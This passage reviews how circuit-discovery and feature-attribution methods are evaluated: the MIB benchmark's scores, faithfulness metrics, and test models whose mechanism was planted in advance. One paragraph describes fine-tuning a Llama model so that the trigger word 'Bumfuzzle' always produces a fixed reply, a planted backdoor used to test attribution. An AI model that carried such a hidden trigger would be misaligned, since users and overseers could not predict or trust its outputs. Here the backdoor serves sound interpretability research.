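The track has four tasks: indirect object identification, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions that state the answer in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), and school science questions, which come in an easy and a hard set. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. A circuit for a task the model can't do would mean little, so the benchmark includes only combinations of model and task in which the model does well, eleven in all.

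Each input comes with a fixed counterfactual, since methods tested with different counterfactuals would be solving different problems. In one example, Nick and John visit a car dealership, Nick offers someone a nail, and the model has to name that person. The counterfactual replaces the second "Nick" with "Bob", which removes the clue that the answer is "John". Arithmetic counterfactuals use different numbers, and multiple-choice ones change the position or symbol of the right answer.

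Developers compute their scores on training inputs and can check them on a public test set. To enter the leaderboard, they upload either nine circuits of specified sizes or a score for every component or connection. The organisers evaluate the submissions on a private test set. For the indirect object task, the private set has names and objects that don't appear in the public data, so a ranking fitted to particular names should do worse. The private set of colour questions has only 50 examples, too few to separate methods with similar scores.

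### Two areas from one curve

A connection, or edge, carries one component's output to the input of a later component. To test a circuit $C$, the program runs the model on the original input but gives every connection outside the circuit its value from the counterfactual input. Let $m(C)$ be the resulting logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, $N$ the full model, and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, in which every connection carries its counterfactual value. The circuit's faithfulness is

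$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means its logit difference equals the full model's. The ratio can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that make the right answer less likely, such as head L10H7 in GPT-2 small.

Plotting faithfulness against the share $k$ of connections in the circuit gives an insertion curve over connections instead of pixels, with counterfactual activations as the reference value. MIB takes two areas from the curve, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD):

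$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Suppose a method produces circuits of three sizes, and the empty circuit supplies the starting point.

| Share of connections | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Distance from 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The trapezoid rule multiplies the width of each interval by the average of its two end values:

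$$\mathrm{CPR} = 0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 1.05 = 0.945$$

$$\mathrm{CMD} = 0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.145$$

Higher CPR is better, with no upper limit. A method scores well on it by finding the components that help the model give the right answer, so the overshoot to 1.1 raises its CPR. The best CMD is 0, and a method gets closer to that when its circuits behave like the full model, including its weaknesses, so the same overshoot makes its CMD worse.

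Mueller and colleagues also build the circuits differently for the two metrics. For CPR they add the connections with the highest signed scores first, and for CMD those with the largest absolute scores. Edin and colleagues object that CMD therefore penalises a method for correctly finding components with a negative effect, because adding them early lowers faithfulness. This objection is fair for small circuits, but leaving those components out would also raise CMD, because the circuit would then overshoot the full model's performance.

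MIB uses circuits with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the connections. Under the trapezoid rule, the circuit with half the connections contributes 40% of the score, while the four smallest circuits together contribute 1.4%. A ranking that recovers nothing with 1% of the connections and everything with 2% would have a CMD of 0.014. Readers can therefore learn very little from the scores about which method finds the smallest circuits, although small circuits are the ones people can hope to understand.

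The full model, whose faithfulness is always 1, contributes another 25%. A ranking that recovers nothing until every connection is included therefore gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random rankings get a similar CMD, between 0.68 and 0.75, so even a random half of the connections usually recovers almost nothing.

### How the standard methods score

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the gradient estimate to connections. It multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. Two variants average the gradient over several points, as integrated gradients does. EAP-IG-inputs moves the input embeddings in steps from one input to the other and recomputes every activation at each step, while EAP-IG-activations moves the activations directly, one layer at a time. The table gives results on the public test set, with an average for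 each method that ran on all eleven combinations.

| Method | CMD, indirect object, GPT-2 small | CMD, indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, colour questions, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, average | CPR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1.30 |
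| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.27 |

EAP-IG-inputs has the best average on both scores, but its lead over plain EAP on CMD comes entirely from the indirect object task in Qwen-2.5. Plain EAP is slightly better over the other ten task-model combinations, averaging 0.068 against 0.073. The activations variant is best or joint best on most combinations but does badly on the science questions with Llama, scoring 0.30 on the easy set and 0.37 on the hard one. The case for integrated gradients is much stronger on CPR, where both variants clearly beat plain EAP on average.

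Methods that score whole components do badly partly because MIB counts including a component as including all its outgoing connections, so their circuits reach the size limit quickly.

The strong results for integrated gradients don't extend to input maps. Edin and colleagues also used integrated gradients to score the input tokens of Qwen-2.5 1.5B, a larger model from the same family as the one in MIB. On five of six text datasets, its comprehensiveness was 0.03 or less, so removing the tokens it ranked highest hardly changed the output. GIM, their own method, scored between 0.51 and 0.83 on the same five.

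### Why exact effects can choose a worse set

Exact edge patching measures what the gradient methods estimate, yet on the indirect object task its CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 small and 0.49 for Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is so slow. They also point out that it tests connections one at a time, while a circuit's faithfulness depends on how the connections work together. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) shows that the effect of changing one pathway can depend on another that enters the same component.

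The four-feature model shows that this problem would remain with unlimited data. The best circuit with two of its four mediators is $m_3$ with either $m_1$ or $m_2$, which has a faithfulness of 1. Noising gives exact effects of 0, 0, 0.3 and 0, so it ranks $m_3$ first and leaves the other three tied. If we break the tie by picking $m_4$, the output is 0.4 and the faithfulness is $(0.4 - 0.1)/0.8 = 0.375$. Denoising gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, so it ranks the redundant mediators $m_1$ and $m_2$ highest, and that pair has a faithfulness of 0.625. Integrated gradients ranks a best pair first when all the mediators move together, because it gives $m_1$ and $m_2$ 0.25 each and $m_3$ 0.3.

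EAP-IG-inputs also changes everything together, which may partly explain its success. But considering connections jointly is not enough by itself. UGS learns which connections to keep by training a mask over all of them at once, and it did worse than the gradient methods on the colour questions with Qwen-2.5.

The benchmark can't show how exact patching would perform on larger models. Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for each connection, and Mueller and colleagues left out any method that took more than a week. They report exact patching for only three of the eleven combinations of model and task, none of them with Gemma-2 or Llama. They also have no UGS results for those models, because UGS needed more memory than an 80 GB graphics card has.

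### Later entries

GIM's average CPR was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs, and it scored higher on all eleven combinations. GIM estimates joint effects, which may be why it does well here even though it was worse than plain attribution patching on single heads. Its CMD was only comparable to that of the integrated-gradient variants. Edin and colleagues think GIM is better at telling helpful components from harmful ones, which matters for CPR but not for CMD, where the ranking ignores the sign.

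A very high CPR also means that the circuit behaves quite differently from the model. On the indirect object task in Gemma-2, GIM's CPR was 3.54, so averaged over circuit sizes, its circuits favoured the right name more than three times as strongly as the full model did.

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a shared task on MIB. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that three teams entered eight circuit methods and that "there is no clear winner", because the best method depends on which score is used.

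In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, the best entry from Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) averages the scores from EAP, its two integrated-gradient variants and a learned mask that starts from the EAP-IG-inputs scores. Across three model-task combinations, its average CPR was 1.83, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG-inputs, and both had an average CMD of 0.03.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in another paper, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how they chose connections. They found 9.1% of the connections in GPT-2 small had a positive score on some samples of the indirect object data and a negative score on others. Filtering out unstable connections improved CPR in most of their validation tests. For CMD, they reserved part of each circuit for connections with positive scores and used integer programming to find the valid circuit with the highest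 total score. This lowered CMD in four of six test cases but never by more than 0.003.

Integer programming was much better than the usual greedy search at maximising the total score, but the circuits it found were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores themselves are too inaccurate, though even exact scores would not be enough when components are redundant.

Arad and colleagues also describe a method that scores whole paths from input to output. It did as well as any other on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, but did much worse on the same task in Qwen-2.5, with a CMD of 0.57. Success on GPT-2 small, the most studied model in this field, is therefore weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere.

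Small differences between entries' scores are hard to trust. When Nikankin and colleagues ran EAP-IG on the indirect object task in Gemma-2, it had a CPR of 5.62, while Mueller and colleagues report 3.20 and 2.07 for its two variants on the same public test set. Mondorf and colleagues also could not exactly reproduce the public baselines. In the shared task's results, the entries' scores come from the private test set, but the standard gradient methods' scores match Mueller and colleagues' public results. The choice of test set can matter, since plain EAP had a CMD of 0.11 on Llama's easy science questions in the public set and 0.20 in the private one.

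The broad ranking of methods seems to hold on a new task. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied how an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it, using four Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Methods that score connections beat those that score components in every comparison, and EAP-IG beat EAP in seven of eight.

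### Scores depend on the ablation and the formula

MIB always ablates the components outside a circuit by replacing their activations with counterfactual values, which gives an advantage to methods that compute their scores with the same values. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual activations, 0.29 with average activations and 0.30 with fixed values trained to do as little damage as possible. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the counterfactual version is closest to the evaluation. On a small model whose circuit they knew in advance, that version was slightly worse than the other two. Its lead on the main benchmark therefore doesn't show that it is better at finding the connections a model uses.

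Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show how much a circuit's measured faithfulness can change with the test method. They retested the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the indirect object task, which originally recovered 87% of the logit difference. The original test replaced the outputs of components outside the circuit with averages, at specific token positions. Replacing connections instead of whole components raised the result much higher, to a median well over 100%. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered the result, as did replacing activations at every token position.

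The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, but averaging the two ratios, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher values with the second. They also found that scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be good even when the circuit fails on many prompts.

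In some cases, no single type of ablation is correct, because each defines a different task. Miller and colleagues describe a tiny transformer that computes, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each token. Setting its value to zero destroys that information, so the circuit must include the connection. Replacing the value with one from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input, so the circuit can omit the connection. Three automated methods seemed to miss part of the true circuit when researchers defined it by zero ablation, but all three found it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined it by the kind of ablation the methods themselves used.

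MIB makes comparisons fairer by fixing these choices, but its results apply only to those choices. Papers that use its scores sometimes change the formula. Owusu and colleagues cap faithfulness at 1 before computing CPR, so their best result of 0.971 is close to the maximum, whereas on MIB it would be below average for EAP-IG-inputs. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports that its method is comparable to EAP and EAP-IG-inputs. On the indirect object task, it gives EAP-IG-inputs CPR values between 0.97 and 1.50, while Mueller and colleagues' values start at 1.63, possibly because *Circuit Fingerprints* ranked connections by absolute value for both scores.

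### Faithful circuits and the model's own mechanism

A circuit can have perfect faithfulness and still leave out part of the mechanism. In the example model, the circuit with $m_1$ and $m_3$ has a faithfulness of 1, although it omits $m_2$, which the model uses in exactly the same way as $m_1$. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure completeness without knowing the true circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that faithfulness also doesn't explain what the components in a circuit do, and proposes a separate benchmark for such explanations.

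In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) question whether faithfulness can even be used to identify the better of two circuits. They compared circuits of equal size found by the same method. They measured faithfulness as how close a circuit's predicted probabilities were to the full model's on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they then measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, for one task, the correct answer. In both tests, they replaced activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts.

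On four tasks in pretrained language models, the circuit that scored better on faithfulness did worse on the second test in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the discovery method, with EAP-IG having the highest rate. Using the logit difference instead of the full set of probabilities gave a similar overall rate, so MIB's choice of measure does not avoid the problem.

Most of these errors were small. The preferred circuit did worse by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, or one or two prompts in 100, and chance probably explains some of the reversals. Larger errors occurred when Geng and colleagues made their own circuits by swapping connections or heads in and out of published ones. In 333 of the 2,879 reversals on the four tasks, the preferred circuit did worse by at least five points. These errors are a reason to distrust a lead of a few hundredths on MIB, but they hardly affect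 a gap like the one between 0.02 and 0.49.

Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the replacement of everything outside a circuit, which changes the inputs to the components inside it. The faithfulness score may then rank a circuit that works well with the replaced values above one that better reproduces the model's behaviour. To test this, they selected 100 reversals that persisted on new prompts and restored the full model's activations on some of the connections outside both circuits. For 96 of the pairs, they found a set of connections whose restoration made the score rank the better circuit first, on new prompts as well. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they could choose from was enough.

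This is good evidence that the replaced values affect which circuit ranks higher, but weaker evidence that they cause the errors, because the search tried up to 50 random sets for each pair and needed only one to work. Running the same search on pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly would show how easily restoration can reverse any ranking. The second test also replaces activations outside the circuit, so it measures whether a circuit gives the model's answers under those conditions, not whether it works the way the intact model does.

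## Testing on models whose mechanism is known

Checking whether a circuit is complete requires knowing the true circuit, so researchers also test attribution methods on models whose mechanism they chose in advance. They alter the data so that a model must rely on a planted feature, write a network's weights by hand, or train a network to follow a given circuit. Each approach needs its own check that the model uses the intended mechanism.

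### Planting a feature the model must use

Adding a predictive feature to a dataset doesn't force a model to use it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell apart two images, each with one object in the centre and another at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy and kept it when shown only the edge objects, but did no better than guessing when shown only the centre objects. A benchmark that counted both objects as relevant would have penalised a map that correctly highlighted only the edge object.

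Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, prevent this by making the original features useless. In the simplest version, they give photographs of two bird species random labels, then alter only the images with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark. More generally, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A model that ignores the alteration then has an expected accuracy of at most

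$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

so any expected accuracy above $p^*$ must come from the alteration. A model could beat $p^*$ by luck on a finite test set, but with $r = 0.5$ and 200 test images, the probability of reaching 95% that way is below $10^{-43}$.

A model can also learn from the absence of an alteration. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, the model can classify an image as negative because there is no watermark at the top. Zhou and colleagues therefore count a pixel as relevant if any of the alterations could have changed it.

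They trained 100 classifiers on images of pairs of similar species, altered with blur, noise, a watermark, or a change in brightness or hue. For the 70% of classifiers with over 95% accuracy, they measured how much of each map's total absolute attribution fell in the relevant region. They expected nearly all of it to fall there, but none of the five methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close. SHAP did best, averaging 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image. SHAP also gave more attribution to larger watermarks, although people most need help finding the subtle ones.

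Expecting nearly 100% may be too strict, because even a highly accurate model's score can depend on features that don't change its decision. Suppose a watermark adds 10 to the score, its absence subtracts 10, and the bird's colour shifts the score by up to 3. The model never makes a mistake, but a correct map should still give the colour some attribution.

When $r$ is above 0.5, the original features are partly informative, and Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the classifier's accuracy between the relevant region and the rest of the image. A perfect classifier has an accuracy of 1 with the region alone or the whole image, at most $r$ with the rest alone, and 0.5 with neither. The region's Shapley value is then at least $\tfrac12[(1-0.5)+(1-r)]$. Since the values sum to 0.5, the region's share is at least $1.5-r$. Many maps gave the region a smaller share. This is weaker evidence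 than the results for random labels, because a share of accuracy over a dataset differs from a share of one prediction's score.

For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The model's accuracy was over 97%, but articles received only 8.6% of its attention, barely above their 7.9% share of the words. The model was a recurrent network that mixes information between neighbouring words before applying attention, so information about an article can reach other positions. This may explain the low weights, but it also makes attention weights a poor guide to which words matter. Models that first select a few words and classify from those alone did much better, selecting nearly all the articles and little else.

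### Writing the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues avoid training altogether. Their main network determines which of four colours covers the most pixels in an image. It starts from a building block that outputs 1 if an integer $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

Two of these blocks together detect one exact integer, and three integer detectors recognise a colour from its red, green and blue values. Convolutional layers then count the pixels of each colour. The true map gives 1 to every pixel of the most common colour and 0 to the background. It gives −1 to pixels of the other three colours because they raise the competing scores. Anyone can check this by adding or removing a coloured pixel, which changes one count by exactly one.

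The network also imitates the unpredictable behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs. Extra channels respond to any colour other than the four and the dark grey background, including black, the usual reference value. Random connections add these responses to the counts.

Zhang and colleagues measure a map's precision, the share of its attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and its recall, how fully it covers those pixels. A method fails if the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $F_1$, is below 0.5.

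| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | Passes if signs are ignored, but often confuses positive and negative contributions |
| LIME | Passes or fails depending on the program that divides the image into patches |
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | Pass with the true background as the reference, fail with black |
| Grad-CAM, Extremal Perturbation | Pass for positive contributions, cannot show negative ones |

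The failure of integrated gradients with a black reference is weaker evidence against the method than it seems. Changing a background pixel to black changes this network's output, so a map with a black reference should attribute some of the output to the background. The benchmark counts this attribution as an error because its true map uses the grey background as the reference.

#### Testing the perturbation tests

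Because they knew the true map, Zhang and colleagues could also check whether ordinary perturbation tests rank methods correctly. They tested insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N, which removes random sets of pixels and correlates the change in output with the pixels' total attribution. The replacement pixels were black. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each test's ranking of the methods and the ranking by $F_1$.

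| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

On the first network, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the true one. However, these correlations don't match the eight methods' ranks in the paper's appendix. The insertion correlation calculated from those ranks is −0.36 on the first network and 0.76 on the second, an even larger contrast.

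The appendix also defines the true ranking differently for the two networks, using pixels of the winning colour for the first and all coloured pixels for the second. The correlation between the first network's insertion ranking and the second network's true ranking is 0.50, so much of the improvement may come from the change in definition. The experiment shows that perturbation tests can misjudge maps badly, but not how much of the error comes from unfamiliar inputs. Using the same true map for both networks would separate the two causes.

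The correlations were between 0.94 and 1.00 on another hand-built network, which counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30. This agreement was almost guaranteed because Zhang and colleagues had adapted the tests to change one pixel at a time and count how often the output changed, which amounts to counting white pixels.

### One behaviour at a time

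In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks that each isolate one behaviour, much as a unit test checks one function of a program. One feature can switch off another's contribution in the cancellation network, and one feature sets the weight of another in the interaction network. The table gives each method's mean squared error against the true scores on the hand-built networks. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values by adding features in random orders.

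| Method | Weighted sum | Cancellation | Interaction | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 3.287 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| LIME, linear | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.352 |

Some of these errors come from how Lee and colleagues define the true scores. Suppose $x$ alone would add 2 to the output and $c$ cancels it. Their true scores are 2 for $x$ and −2 for $c$, which assumes that $x$ is added first. The exact Shapley values are 1 and −1, because they average over both orders and $x$ adds nothing if $c$ is already there. Shapley sampling would therefore be counted as wrong here even if it computed the Shapley values exactly. More seriously, the gradient methods give both features zero, which Lee and colleagues attribute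 to the cancellation pushing the gradients of hidden units to zero.

The perfect interaction score of integrated gradients depends on how Lee and colleagues wrote the network. On a network trained to do the same task, integrated gradients had an error of 0.084, compared with 0.074 for Shapley sampling. The feature $c$ is always 0 or 1 in the data, but integrated gradients also uses values in between, where two networks can differ even if they have the same outputs on the data. Suppose the weight of $x$ is 1 when $c = 0$ and 3 when $c = 1$. At $x = 2$, $c = 1$, the true scores are 6 for $x$ and 0 for $c$. If the network's weight changes smoothly between the two values, so that $f = x(1+2c)$, integrated gradients gives 4 for $x$ and 2 for $c$.

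Models whose mechanism is known can also expose software errors. In one of the networks, some features add the same amount to every class's score, so they can't affect the predicted probabilities. When Lee and colleagues ran the version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a popular software library, it still gave these features large attributions, with an average error of 62.9. They traced this to a normalisation step that the library applied at the wrong layer, and correcting it reduced the error to zero. On an ordinary network, researchers might have mistaken the same fault for a disagreement between methods.

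Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model to give a fixed one-character reply whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They made a mild version and a more heavily trained one, and both gave the reply every time. On the heavily trained version, removing one token at a time gave the trigger word all the attribution, while integrated gradients gave it a score of 0.040 out of 1.

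On the mild version, no method scored above 0.078, including the removal of single tokens. Removal measures each token's effect directly, so the low score suggests that other words also affected the probability of the reply, even though the trigger always works. The correct attribution is clearer in the heavily trained version, but that version is less like a normal model, since it solved only 8% of a set of maths problems, compared with about 50% for the mild version.

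### Image cells that cannot matter

Researchers can cut connections in an ordinary trained network so that some parts of the input are known to have no effect on a given output. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) arranged four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and passed each one separately through the convolutional layers of an ImageNet classifier. Each cell had its own copy of the final classification layers, so the score for the top-left photograph could not depend on the other three. Any attribution to those three is therefore an error. The bottom-right photograph showed the same class as the top-left one, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

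Gradient methods were nearly perfect, because the gradient for a disconnected cell is exactly zero. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. It averages the gradients to give each feature map a single weight for the whole grid, so a feature map that responds to dogs highlights every dog. Layer-CAM, a variant that doesn't average the gradients, avoids this error. RISE was noisy because its random masks cover cells together, so irrelevant cells receive some of the credit for the relevant one.

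Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't measure how well a map distributes attribution within the relevant cell. A map that scattered its scores at random within that cell would pass. When they let all four photographs influence the output, the gradient methods' input maps placed positive attribution almost as often outside the target photograph as inside it. This isn't necessarily an error, since the model can then use features from the other photographs.

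### Compiling and training known circuits

For internal components, the known answer is a circuit. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the program determines which attention heads and MLP layers implement it. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object in *InterpBench* that these compiled transformers are very unlike trained networks, because most of their weights and activations are zero and no two features share the same directions in activation space.

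Gupta and colleagues instead train a new transformer to follow the compiled circuit. An existing procedure, interchange intervention training, matches each step of the program to a component. During training, it patches a component with its activation from another input, makes the same swap in the program, and penalises any difference between the two outputs. But it never patches the components that have no counterpart in the program, so these can end up performing part of the computation.

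Their stricter version adds a penalty for this. If $y_b$ is the right answer for input $b$, and $Y(b, V(s))$ is the network's output when an unmatched component $V$ takes its activation from input $s$, the extra loss is

$$\sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; Y(b, V(s))\big)$$

so patching an unmatched component should leave the answer unchanged. Training of the main 16 networks continued until both kinds of patch gave the right result every time on held-out data. Gupta and colleagues then measured how often patching each component changed the output. Components outside the circuit had little effect in these networks, but often had large effects in networks trained without the extra penalty.

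The planted circuit matches the model's behavior only under some interventions. Replacing activations with their averages changed the output only for activations inside the circuit, but setting them to zero (zero ablation) also changed it for activations outside. Gupta and colleagues think this may mean that the planted circuits are not entirely correct, though they also note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

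InterpBench now has 86 networks, including one for a simplified version of the indirect object task. On the main 16, the best methods were ACDC, which uses patching to decide which connections to keep, and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. The difference between them was not statistically significant. Plain edge attribution patching did poorly, which may be partly due to how the networks were trained. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in these networks, possibly because they had trained them to perfect accuracy.

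### Recovering known connections

Mueller and colleagues include a similar test in MIB, using one network they trained to follow the simplified indirect object circuit. Because they know which connections belong to the circuit, they can score a ranking without measuring faithfulness. They use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a random connection inside the circuit scores higher than a random one outside it, counting a tie as half. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random rankings average 0.5.

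| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |
| Random | 0.44 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.74 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |

The random result is 0.06 away from its expected value, so small differences between methods on this single network mean little. The low score for exact patching is too far from 0.5 to dismiss this way. Mueller and colleagues suggest the same two causes as for its poor CMD on Qwen-2.5: using too few examples and testing connections one at a time.

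Neither suggestion fully explains a score below chance, because noise from a small sample should pull the score towards 0.5, and so does simple redundancy. In the four-feature model, $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are in the circuit and $m_4$ is not. Noising gives 0, 0, 0.3 and 0 respectively, so the AUROC is $(0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/3 \approx 0.67$. A score of 0.28 requires true connections to rank systematically below irrelevant ones.

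This could happen if the ranking uses signed effects and many true connections lower the score of the right answer. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, about the same as the gradient methods. But EAP estimates the same signed effects and scored 0.73, so this explanation holds only if EAP's estimates often had a different sign from the measurements. Recomputing both scores with absolute values on the same examples would test this explanation.

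### Are these models too simple?

The main objection to all these tests is that the models are simpler than the ones people want to explain. The InterpBench networks are very small, and each performs only one task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a more specific difference when they measured the interaction between each component and the rest of the model in the 129 compiled Tracr programs in InterpBench's repository. In 99 of the programs, the interaction was below $10^{-5}$ for every component and pair of inputs.

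This is because Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can occur only if a later operation combines the patched variable with something else that differs between the inputs, such as when it compares two counts. Most compiled programs therefore contain nothing like the redundant pair $m_1$ and $m_2$, so they are an easy test for methods that score components one at a time. The measurement covers only the compiled programs, and the networks that Gupta and colleagues trained to imitate them may behave differently.

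Gupta and colleagues reply that a method that can't find the circuit in such a simple network won't give faithful results in a large language model. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument for input maps. If a method's developers claim that it works for a class of models, one counterexample in that class refutes the claim, but passing a test on one model doesn't prove that the method works on the others.

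This reply holds against general claims, but it is weaker as a prediction about trained networks, because an artificial model can also be unusually hard. On the cancellation task, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suggest that trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients are exactly zero. A failure on a known model therefore matters most when its cause, such as Grad-CAM's averaging over the whole image, would also be present in the model of interest.

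Zhou and colleagues recommend a more realistic version of the test. Before using an attribution method on a real model, developers should train a model that is guaranteed to rely on a known feature and check that the method highlights it. The results are more likely to carry over to the real model if both models use the same architecture and the same kind of data.

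## Checking that a high score comes through the model's usual computation

If a model has a planted mechanism, researchers can check directly whether a map's high score comes through the model's usual computation. Otherwise, they have to combine tests on the input with tests on the internal components.

### Where input tests and mediation tests meet

The two kinds of test coincide before a transformer's first layer. The residual stream at each position there contains only the token's embedding and positional information, so replacing the embedding with another word's is the same as editing the text. Noising one token there is therefore the first step of a deletion test that uses the other word as the reference value.

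The tests give different results in later layers because attention moves information between positions. Suppose the four-feature model is a network with one position per feature. Its first layer gathers the first three features at position 4, and the network computes its output from that position. Noising one position at a time before the first layer gives effects of 0, 0, 0.3 and 0 for positions 1 to 4. Noising after it gives 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, so position 4 has the whole effect even though the model ignores $x_4$.

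*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing in a language model. Copying the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a prompt about the Colosseum changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The word "Tower" alone doesn't identify Paris, so the state must also contain information from "Eiffel". A heat map of internal effects by position can therefore look like a token map even though the effect at one position can depend on information from other tokens.

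### Causal tracing of factual recall

The best-known maps of this kind come from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, for example when it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising. The counterfactual input is the same prompt with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. They restored one clean state at a time, at one token and layer, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

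Across 1,000 facts that the model predicted correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. This drop is the total effect, and it is the same quantity that an input test on the whole subject would measure with noise as the reference value. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 percentage points. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model's output is computed from them.

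Meng and colleagues then separated the MLP layers from the attention layers. Restoring a single layer's output had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention layers recovered 1.6. Zhang and Nanda found a much weaker peak with word swaps than with noise. They also found that restoring several layers together gives a more pronounced peak than adding up their separate effects.

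The peak at the last token is consistent with the model having gathered the whole name by then, so it doesn't show that the last word is the main evidence. The position of the peak also varies. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the states at "Mitsubishi" were decisive and those at "Electric" had little effect.

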